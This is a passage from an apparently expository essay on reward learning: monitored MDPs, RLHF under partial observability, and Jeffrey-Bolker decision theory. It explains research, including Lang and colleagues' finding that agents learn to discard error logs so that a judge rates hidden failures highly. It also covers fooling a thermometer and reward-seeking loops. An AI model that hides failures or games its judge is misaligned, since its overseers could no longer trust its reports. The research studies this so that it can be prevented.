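$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t)(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Here $t$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment, $\tau$ is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. The regret is averaged over the agent's prior, so the bound does not guarantee low regret in a world with very little prior weight.

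A rough calculation explains the cube root. If the agent cares about roughly the next $N$ steps and tests once every $T$ steps, it spends about $1/T$ of its time testing and gets $N/T$ results. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of results, to about $\sqrt{T/N}$. The losses from testing and from error balance when $T$ is the cube root of $N$. For a million steps, the agent should test about once every 100 steps and will lose about 1% of the reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that saw every reward would lose about 0.1%.

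The same rate appears in the theory of *partial monitoring*, which studies repeated choices with incomplete feedback. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorts problems with two outcomes into four classes, and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves a similar result for a wider family. Over $n$ rounds, the unavoidable regret is zero in "trivial" problems and grows like $\sqrt n$ in "easy" ones, $n^{2/3}$ in "hard" ones and $n$ in "hopeless" ones, such as the two-button problem. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000 for an easy problem and 10,000 for a hard one. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes hard problems as those in which the learner must give up a lot to get information, as Clippy does.

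### What the definition leaves out

Kosoy's definition assumes that the agent acts and observes forever, which makes it hard to represent an agent that cares about what happens after its own destruction. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save its client from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body. The simplest way to represent the robot's destruction is a special observation that it receives on every later step. But then "destroyed, with the client alive" and "destroyed, with the client dead" lead to identical predictions, so they are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. The robot therefore can't make its sacrifice depend on whether the client would survive. Similarly, a donor with this kind of reward couldn't care what a bequest achieved after their death.

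Kosoy considers three solutions. The robot could believe that it will carry on as a ghost that sees the room but can't affect it. It would then make different predictions for the two outcomes, but Kosoy thinks this approach is too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. A designer could instead allow many "dead" states with different rewards and have the robot maximise expected utility under its prior. The robot would then no longer be guaranteed to learn, but death is a trap anyway, so the regret theorem wouldn't apply.

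Kosoy's third suggestion is to give the agent an outside advisor who knows about the traps. The agent could then value outcomes after its death and still learn about everything else, though Kosoy had not proved this. The agent would also help shut itself down if the advisor would do so.

The definition also excludes any value that depends on a difference the agent could never detect. Few people would miss the Flying Spaghetti Monster, but what an agent can detect depends on its own sensors and actions. If the sorting robot could never weigh anything or learn about weight in some other way, it couldn't even have the goal of sorting by weight, although its owner could check the bins with a kitchen scale. Someone who cares about travellers who have gone beyond the reach of any signal has a similar problem. (Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, later proposed agents whose hypotheses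 concern physical states and computations, which may make such values easier to express.)

The definition by itself also does not prevent an agent from fooling its instruments. If a designer defines the tank controller's reward by an experiment that reads the thermometer immediately, the controller can still raise its reward by warming the thermometer with a match. Waiting ten minutes before the reading would defeat the match, but not a small heater taped to the thermometer. Each added check rules out some tricks, but any reward of this kind would be the same for a perfect, permanent fake as for the real thing, because both would lead to the same predictions.

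The designer also has to specify the reward for every possible set of predictions. Kosoy hoped the designer could define a reward in a single ontology and then extend it, perhaps by choosing the extension whose experiment has the shortest computer program. Kosoy saw no reason to expect de Blanc's translation to produce an affine reward.

### A monitor that may show the reward

Kosoy does not consider a reward legitimate if no experiment could estimate it. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, allow such rewards and ask how the agent should handle them. A *Markov decision process* is the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A *monitored* one adds a separate process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The agent sees both states and acts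 on both processes. The environment always produces a reward, but the monitor may show the agent a blank instead of a number. The agent must maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including the environmental rewards it never sees.

In earlier work, such as *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent could see any reward by accepting a fixed penalty. But the monitor, which determines what rewards the agent sees, may not always allow this. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors in some of the rooms. If it spills water while the owner is out and the floor dries in time, it never gets any negative feedback. The monitor affects only what the robot sees, not the reward itself, so the spill is still bad and the robot gains nothing by spilling where nobody will notice.

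When an agent cannot see a reward, its behavior depends on how it interprets the blank. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. The two moves in a round trip between A and B have rewards of −10 and 2, and those in a round trip between B and C have rewards of 1 and −1. The agent can see the reward for any move by asking, with no penalty. If it treats a blank as zero, it will travel back and forth between A and B and ask only on the move with a reward of 2. It will believe that each round trip earns 2, although the actual total is −8.

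Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of treating missing rewards in a grid of nine cells with a goal worth 1. In the simplest version, the agent could give up 0.2 of reward to see the reward for a step. A second version added cells with a penalty of 10. In a third, the agent instead used a button to turn monitoring on or off, and lost 0.2 for every step monitoring was on. The table shows the versions in which the agent learned the best policy. The results were the same in all 100 runs.

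| How the agent treats a blank | Fee | Fee and penalties | Button and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | No | No | No |
| Learns nothing from that step | No | No | No |
| Values the environment and the monitor separately, then adds the values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Values them separately and puts the environment first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fills in the average reward it has seen for the same cell and move | Yes | Yes | Yes |

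Agents that treated unseen rewards as zero walked across the penalty cells when monitoring was off. Agents that learned nothing from steps with unseen rewards either kept giving up reward to turn monitoring on or moved at random when it was off. The last method succeeded because a penalty seen once with monitoring on still counts when monitoring is off.

Parisi and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy in the long run under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, every reward must be visible at least sometimes, and the monitor must show either the real reward or a blank. The match under the thermometer breaks the last condition. The agent also learns more slowly than one that can see every reward, which learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

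### Why optimism fails

"In the long run" assumes the agent keeps exploring, but a common method of exploration fails here. An *optimistic* agent assumes anything it hasn't tried is excellent. It tries the most promising option, and if the reward is disappointing, it lowers its estimate and moves on. This works well when the agent sees every reward.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which an optimistic agent never learns which coin is worth more. A corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end, and the agent starts near the left. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The agent expects both coins to be excellent, so it skips the button and takes the nearer coin. Because it doesn't see the coin's value, it has no reason to lower its estimate,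 and it keeps taking the small coin for as long as it runs. The best policy is to take the large coin without ever pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing the button at least once.

An agent that draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it can fail in the same way, because pushing the button is a waste under every hypothesis. Kosoy's agent also does this, but avoids the problem by running its experiment between episodes whether or not the current hypothesis recommends it.

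Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's solution also separates exploring from earning reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. If it has neglected an action in some state for too long, it goes there to try it by the quickest route it knows, whatever reward it expects. To learn these routes, the agent gives itself a signal for reaching its target, which no monitor can hide. It explores less often over time. In tests on several small worlds with five kinds of monitor, only this method, out of six, found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every setting. Hiding half of the nonzero rewards at random was enough to make the optimistic agent settle on a bad policy.

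### Rewards that nobody ever shows the agent

No method of exploration helps if a reward never becomes visible. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) call a problem *unsolvable* if no single policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent can't tell apart. They call it *hopeless* if every policy is best under at least one of those reward functions, as when the monitor never shows the agent any reward.

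In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never see. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. It should therefore go up, even if the treasure is on the left.

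An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between episodes in which the agent tries to observe rewards it has never seen and episodes in which it pursues the highest return, treating any reward still unseen as the worst possible. They proved the first bound on how many steps such an agent follows a policy noticeably worse than the one with the best worst-case return. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as large when a reward is visible 5% of the time as when it is always visible. They also showed, for a simpler problem, that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

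The new method beat the one based on visit counts in 43 of 48 test problems and did about equally well in the other five. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps in the one problem where the researchers tested this. In that problem some cells had rewards that were never visible, and the new agent learned to avoid them while the older one kept visiting them. But those hidden rewards were all −10, the worst value in the problem, so assuming the worst was correct. The assumption would do badly in the donor's case, because a donor who never sees the result of a gift and assumes the worst will keep the money even if the nets would have saved many children.

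The donor can do better by looking at trials of nets in other places and assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this kind of reasoning with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room of 100 cells. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The room has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, too many for a table of averages, so a neural network predicts the rewards.

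In one experiment the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot sees nothing that rules out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. But the network treated plants alike wherever they stood, and the robot collected almost as much reward on the right as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different.

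To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks' reward estimates tend to be similar for familiar plants but differ for unfamiliar ones. The most cautious policy maximized the lowest reward from ten networks drawn at random. In a test with several new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half, the ordinary robot watered one kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often, and it watered familiar plants in the same half 16% more often than the ordinary robot. It would have been just as reluctant to water the new plants if they had badly needed it.

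## A human judge who sees only part of what happened

The watering robot never saw some of its rewards, but every reward it did see was correct. When rewards come from a person's judgement, they may be wrong, because the person may have seen only part of what the agent did.

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A judge compares pairs of histories, meaning complete records of what the model did and what resulted. A program infers a reward function from the judge's choices, and developers train the model to maximise it.

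The standard method assumes that the judge usually chooses the better history, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. If $G(s)$ is the return of history $s$, the probability of choosing $s$ over $s'$ is

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G(s)-G(s'))}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the judge is. At $\beta=1$, the judge chooses a history that is better by 0.5 about 62% of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 88% of the time. The program runs this calculation backwards. If the judge chooses one history 88% of the time, it must be better by 2. With enough comparisons, the program learns the difference between any two histories, which fixes the return function up to a constant. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so the program has learned all it needs.

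The method depends on the judge's mistakes. A judge who always chose the better history would reveal only the ranking of the histories, and a ranking is not enough to compare gambles, as with the traveller's three cities. The proof, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, also assumes that the judge sees each history in full.

### Training on what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that last assumption. Their agent sees everything, but the judge sees only some observations, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about the rest. The judge then compares the returns that each set of observations leads them to expect. If the program wrongly assumes that the judge saw everything, it infers

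$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s'),$$

where $O(s)$ is what the judge observes when $s$ happens and $B(s'\mid O(s))$ is the judge's credence that $s'$ happened. Training on this function produces the policy whose results look best to the judge.

Their main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and is worth −6 instead of −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

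Suppose the installation works half the time, and the judge gives a credence of 0.5 to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The three sensible policies then compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True expected return | How good it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards error messages | 3 | 4.5 |

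The agent learns to discard error messages. A visible failure brings the total to −4 and a hidden one brings it to −5, but the judge rates the hidden failure at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 the agent would have earned by stopping. A more suspicious judge would prevent this. With an extra penalty of 1 for hiding, the agent switches to normal logging once the judge's suspicion exceeds 5/6. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with different penalties and degrees of suspicion, the behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

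Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and the judge's suspicion is 0.9. Stopping is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the judge, who suspects the agent is hiding a failure. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

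When the chance of success is above zero but below 1/3, stopping is best, but the agent won't learn to stop however suspicious the judge is. Discarding errors always looks better to the judge, because a failed installation then leaves the same log as stopping, while a successful one is visible.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Both failures can be defined generally by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which the judge overrates its results, counting zero when the judge doesn't overrate them. Its *underestimation error* is the same average for underrating. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the judge. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference policy. For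 example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending an hour-long meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues proved that if the judge's observations are a fixed function of what happens, training can't go wrong without at least one of these. More exactly, suppose one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't. The second must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The reason is simple accounting:

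$$\text{apparent return}=\text{true return}+\text{overestimation}-\text{underestimation}.$$

The second policy has a higher apparent return than the first but a lower true return, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. For the agent that discards errors, the apparent return is 4.5, which is the true return of 3 plus an overestimation of 1.5 minus an underestimation of 0.

The word "deceptive" implies more than the definition requires. In another example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. If the judge is 90% confident that a log without errors means NumPy was installed, the agent learns to stop after Python, since it gets credit for NumPy anyway. This is deceptive inflation, although the agent has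 hidden nothing and may have no notion of what the judge believes. However, Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited time or saw only part of what happened.

The average rating would be correct if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy the agent was following. If the agent always discarded errors, for example, this judge would know it had failed whenever the log didn't mention CUDA. But a judge who knew the policy that well would have little need for the log.

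### What the judge's choices cannot reveal

A program designed to correct for the judge's limited view might still be unable to work out the return function, even if it is given unlimited comparisons, what the judge saw, and exactly what the judge believed.

For example, outcomes X and Y might both produce a blank report. When the report is blank, the judge assigns probability 1/4 to X and 3/4 to Y. A third outcome, Z, is visible and worth 2. The judge's choices show that a blank report is worth 1, so the values of X and Y must satisfy $\tfrac14X+\tfrac34Y=1$. Both outcomes could be worth 1, in which case Z is best. But X could be worth 4 and Y 0, which makes X best, or X could be worth −5 and Y 3, which makes Y best. The judge would make the same choices in all three cases.

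Lang and colleagues proved a theorem that describes exactly what remains unknown. Let $\mathbf B$ be the matrix of the judge's beliefs, with a row for each set of observations and a column for each history. Multiplying it by a return function gives the return the judge expects after each set of observations. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that turns a reward function into a return function. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the judge's choices if and only if

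$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $G$ is the true return function and $c$ is a constant. The set $\ker\mathbf B$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes. Adding 3 to X and subtracting 1 from Y is such a change. The set $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the functions that come from giving each state a reward and adding the rewards up. The functions that belong to both sets make up the *ambiguity*, the differences between candidate return functions that no feedback of this kind could reveal.

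Noise alone doesn't necessarily cause ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the judge gets a report that is right two-thirds of the time. After a report of the first outcome, the judge expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and after a report of the second, 1. The judge's uncertainty has shrunk the difference to 1, a third of its true size, and the program corrects for this to recover the true difference of 3. The ambiguity between X and Y arises because nothing the judge sees ever changes their relative odds.

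Timing can supply the missing information. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves the judge's sight for one or two hours, either to charge or to clean another room. After a one-hour absence the judge has a credence of 0.8 that it was charging, and after a two-hour absence 0.5. If an hour in sight is worth 0, the judge's choices imply that the short absence is worth 1 and the long one 5. If an hour of charging is worth $x$ and an hour of cleaning $y$, then $0.8x+0.2y=1$ and $x+y=5$, so charging is worth 0 and cleaning is worth 5. The program can solve these equations only because $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ encodes the assumption that an hour of cleaning has the same reward in both absences.

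The CUDA example does contain ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The true value of success is 10 in both cases. But if the judge thinks the two cases equally likely, a value of 20 for success with errors discarded and 0 for success with normal logging would fit the judge's choices just as well. With those values and an even chance of success, discarding errors has an expected return of 8 and normal logging −1.5, so an agent could learn to hide failures even though the program had modelled the judge perfectly.

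The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The value of stopping after Python follows from other histories that the judge can identify from the log. The judge's rating of a silent log is an average, with known weights, of that value and the value of a silent success, so the program can work out the value of a silent success from the rating and the value of stopping.

### A small test

Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of training on these examples with a simulated judge whose beliefs they specified. Each comparison came with the exact probability of the judge's choice, so the results don't depend on how much data a real judge could provide. In each setting, all ten runs produced the same policy.

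| Setting | Best policy | Standard training | Training that models the judge's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, suspicion 0.5 | Install with normal logging | Discards errors | Discards errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, suspicion 0.9 | Stop after the drivers | Installs with normal logging | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.9 | Install with default logging | Stops after Python | Installs with default logging |
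| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.1 | Install with default logging | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with default logging |

Modelling the judge's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four settings. It failed in the first because that setting is ambiguous. The second is ambiguous too, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck. So the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

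When there is ambiguity, modelling the judge can even make things worse. If X and Y are both really worth 1, standard training values them correctly and chooses Z, the right option. A program that models the judge's beliefs might instead infer values of 4 and 0 and choose X. Lang and colleagues give a similar example and suggest looking for methods that act cautiously when several return functions fit the judge's feedback, as the cautious watering robot did with unfamiliar plants.

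### Nobody can write down what the judge believes

For CUDA, the simulated judge's beliefs fit in a table with five rows and eight columns. A task with ten steps and 100 possible states at each step could have $10^{20}$ histories, and real judges don't have a credence in each one. Real judges also differ in their beliefs. Lang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations in their work.

Learning the beliefs from the judge's choices doesn't solve the problem, because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. In the first CUDA setting, the judge has a suspicion of 0.5, dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, and rates a log that mentions only the drivers at −2. A judge who was certain that such a log meant a hidden failure, and who would rather not see errors, could give it the same rating. The two would also agree about every other log, even though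 the first wants errors in the log and the second wants the agent to discard them. Similarly, the budget agent's choices depended only on the product of a moral view's credence and scale, so they couldn't reveal either one separately. To separate beliefs from values, the program needs another source of information, such as asking judges what they think happened.

A rough model of the judge's beliefs may be enough in favourable cases. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the return function. The size of the resulting error also depends on the matrix. In the example with two outcomes and a noisy report, suppose the judge believes the report is right with probability 0.67 and the program uses 0.68. The program then calculates a difference of about 2.8 instead of 3. If the probabilities are 0.51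 and 0.52 instead, it calculates 1.5, half the true difference.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the model of the judge much smaller by replacing beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about *features*, the things in the judge's own ontology that matter to the judge. For example, someone reviewing AI-written code might think only about whether it works and how many security flaws it has. Let $\lambda(s)$ be the list of features that history $s$ really has, $\varepsilon(o)$ the list the judge expects after observing $o$, and $v$ the value of each feature. The true return is $v\cdot\lambda(s)$, and the judge's estimate is $v\cdot\varepsilon(o)$. Modeling the judge then takes one expected number per feature for each observation, instead of a credence in every history.

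This still requires knowing the judge's ontology. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different, richer ontology would do instead. Suppose it has its own true features $\lambda^*$ and its own account of the judge's expectations, $\varepsilon^*$. It is enough that some linear map $\Psi$ translates both into the judge's terms:

$$\Psi\lambda^*(s)=\lambda(s)\quad\text{and}\quad\Psi\varepsilon^*(o)=\varepsilon(o).$$

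Any values the judge could have can then also be expressed as values for the richer features. If the richer model leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to the judge's choices gives the correct returns. $\Psi$ has to exist, but nobody has to find it, whereas De Blanc's agent had to find its translation before it could act.

For example, the richer ontology might distinguish ten kinds of security flaw where the reviewer just counts flaws. The translation adds up the ten counts, which is a linear operation, so a linear rule can represent a reviewer who subtracts 4 for each flaw by subtracting 4 for each flaw of any kind. A reviewer who subtracts 4 if there are any flaws at all is harder to represent, because a program with two different flaws should lose 4, but a linear rule that subtracts 4 for each would subtract 8. Adding a feature for "has both flaws", worth +4, fixes this, so an ontology with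 more features is more likely to have a suitable translation.

More features also mean more values to learn. If the reviewer never notices or suspects a certain kind of flaw, no comparison shows how bad it is. A program that uses the reviewer's simple count can assume that this kind of flaw is as bad as the others, but a program that treats it as a separate feature can't make that assumption.

Lang and Forré suggest adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to mimic what the judge would believe, then taking the richer features from its internal representations. They call the proposal preliminary. The adapted model would have to reproduce the judge's mistakes as well as their knowledge. Suppose a reviewer gives a high rating to a program with a flaw they missed. If the model represents the flaw as something the reviewer knew about, the system will infer that the reviewer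 doesn't mind flaws. It is also hard to check that a suitable translation exists if we don't know the judge's ontology.

Other proposals would give the judge more information. Developers could collect a few judgements based on full information and combine them with many that are easier to get. In the example with X and Y, finding out what happened in one case where the report was blank would reveal the value of one outcome, and developers could then work out the value of the other. The judge could also question the AI about what happened. Developers would then not have to model the judge's beliefs, but they would have to extract the AI's own beliefs and translate them into terms the judge understands, which nobody can do reliably.

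### Treating means as ends

A judge who has seen everything so far still has to guess what will happen next, and that guess affects the choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. A good assistant would cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but would look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

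Marklund and colleagues show that an assistant that confuses means with ends can do as badly as possible. Their example has three states, which we can picture as stages in a contractor's work. The contractor waits an average of 15 days for a job, with no reward, then spends an unpleasant day preparing, with a reward of −1, and then completes the job, with a reward of 20. A full cycle takes 17 days on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 a day. The contractor could also keep preparing forever, which earns −1 a day, the worst possible average.

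Suppose someone gives preparation a reward of 2 because it leads to completed jobs, and gets the other rewards right. Under this reward function, preparing forever earns 2 a day, while completing jobs earns only 22/17, or about 1.29, so the best policy is never to finish a job.

The paper's theorem concerns reward functions that mix a state's true reward with its *value*, the future reward expected from that state, relative to the long-run average. If the mixture gives value any fixed share, however small, the agent will prepare forever once the job's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. A share of about 13% is enough in the contractor's case, and 0.2% is enough if the job is worth 1,000 and the average wait is 1,000 days.

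Ordinary training can produce much more confusion than that. Suppose a judge compares two one-move clips that begin in the same state. If the judge considers what each move will lead to, the choice reflects the values of the two resulting states, but the standard method attributes it to their rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and enough such comparisons to connect all the states, the inferred reward function equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the inferred function is a mixture of reward and value.

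They point to an agent that other researchers trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. To finish a level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, collecting the learned reward for being close to success. This behavior fits the theory, but the theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. They do expect real cases to share the example's combination of a goal the agent can't reach often and a step towards it that the agent can repeat.

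Therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder has the same structure. A therapist may first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that learned from which transcripts professionals preferred might come to value the short exercise for its own sake. It would then keep repeating that exercise, because curing the patient would end the exercises. A developer who noticed this could correct it, but the AI might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

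Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose including the judge's expectations in the model of choice, and show that an agent can then infer the judge's goals whatever the judge believes about the future. For example, if two clips end in the same state, the judge expects the same future after both, so the expectations cancel out and the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. But this works only if the judge can see that the clips end in the same state. If one log reports a failed installation and the other hides it, the judge may expect different futures for two computers in the same condition. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their model with the work on judges who see only part of what happened.

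## Assigning value to propositions instead of whole worlds

A judge who compares two clips values each one partly for what it seems likely to lead to. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory treats all value this way. Preferences range over *propositions*, statements that can be true or false, and how much an agent wants a proposition to be true depends on what else it expects to be true along with it. Jeffrey published the theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem soon afterwards.

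Savage's theory, by contrast, needs consequences whose value is already settled. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. The value of swimming and getting cramp depends on the chance of drowning, and so on.

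Savage's remedy was to describe each consequence in enough detail to settle everything the person cares about. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses health insurance to show how demanding this is. Someone deciding whether to buy a policy has to include their health in each consequence as well as a sum of money, because money may be worth more to them when they are sick and have care to pay for, or less because they enjoy it less. They also have to include everything else that affects the value of money in sickness, such as help from family or the state.

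Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that compares the two theories, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Savage's agent has to rank this act even if it thinks the act is impossible.

Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions that it thinks might be true. States, consequences and acts are all propositions, and which is which depends on the problem. Bradley notes that rain is a state for a farmer and a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

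### The averaging rule

The *desirability* of a proposition, written $V$, is the value an agent assigns to its being true. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)},$$

where $P$ is the agent's credence. The desirability of "$A$ or $B$" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be the one that is true.

Suppose the donor has a credence of 0.8 that the charity will deliver the mosquito nets, and gives that proposition a desirability of 6. The donor has a credence of 0.2 that the nets will arrive before the rainy season, when they do the most good, and 0.6 that they will arrive after it has begun. Given that the nets are delivered, the probabilities of early and late arrival are therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If early nets are worth 12 and late nets 4, the weighted average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75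 × 4 = 6, which matches the desirability of delivery, as it should.

The donor can keep dividing propositions. Half of the early nets might end up over beds, which is worth 20, and half in a storeroom, which is worth 4. Early nets are still worth 12 and the delivery is still worth 6. The theory assumes that the donor can always divide a proposition further by adding how some coin would land.

If the donor later decides that late nets are worth only 2, the average falls to 4.5, which conflicts with the original 6. The donor then has to change the value of the delivery, the value of one of the parts, or the shares, and the rule doesn't determine which. Under reductive utility there would be no choice, because the value of the delivery is calculated from the values of complete worlds. Jeffrey's donor could be surer of the 6 than of anything more detailed, and take the conflict as a sign of a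 mistake about the parts.

### What Bolker proved

Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Bolker started from preferences and derived numbers. The preferences range over a collection of propositions that is closed under "not", "and" and "or" (including "or" applied to infinitely many propositions), with the impossible proposition removed. Mathematicians call such a collection a complete Boolean algebra. It must also be *atomless*, meaning that every proposition in it divides into more specific ones. Bolker's conditions on the preferences are:

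- Ordering: the agent can compare any two propositions, and its preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: preferences do not jump at the end of an endless chain of ever stronger or ever weaker propositions.
- Averaging: if $A$ and $B$ are incompatible and $A$ is better, then "$A$ or $B$" lies strictly between them. If they are equally good, "$A$ or $B$" is exactly as good as each.
- Impartiality: a certain test of whether two propositions are equally probable gives the same answer however one carries it out.

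Averaging is easy to accept because "$A$ or $B$" can only come true if $A$ does or $B$ does. It is also weaker than Independence, and people with Allais's preferences don't directly violate it.

To illustrate impartiality, suppose $A$ and $B$ are both worth 0, $C$ is worth 10, and no two of them can be true together. If $A$ has probability 0.1, $B$ has probability 0.3, and $C$ has probability 0.2, then "$A$ or $C$" is worth about 6.7 and "$B$ or $C$" is worth 4. These two combinations would be equally good only if $A$ and $B$ were equally probable, so comparing them tests whether $A$ and $B$ are. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result if $C$ is replaced by any other proposition that is incompatible with $A$ and $B$ and differs from them in value.

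This explanation assumes the averaging formula that the theorem is supposed to prove. Broome finds that unsatisfactory, though one of Savage's conditions has the same defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey openly said of Impartiality, "The axiom is there because we need it". In *The Logic of Decision*, a 1998 talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker compared Impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and asked how much decision theory one could do without it.

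*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) states the theorem for Jeffrey's theory. If an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, there is a probability function $P$ and a desirability function $V$ that obey the averaging rule, and the agent prefers whichever proposition has the higher $V$.

The numbers are less unique than Savage's. Two agents can rank every proposition alike while differing in both credences and desirabilities:

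| | First agent's credence | First agent's desirability | Second agent's credence | Second agent's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water is warm tomorrow | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| The water is cold tomorrow | 0.6 | −2 | 0.3 | −7 |

The second agent's numbers come from the first's by the rules

$$P'=P\,\frac{4+V}{4},\qquad V'=\frac{7V}{4+V}.$$

As long as the first agent values no proposition at −4 or less, $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does, so the two agents always have the same preferences. But the first thinks cold water is more likely, while the second thinks warm water is.

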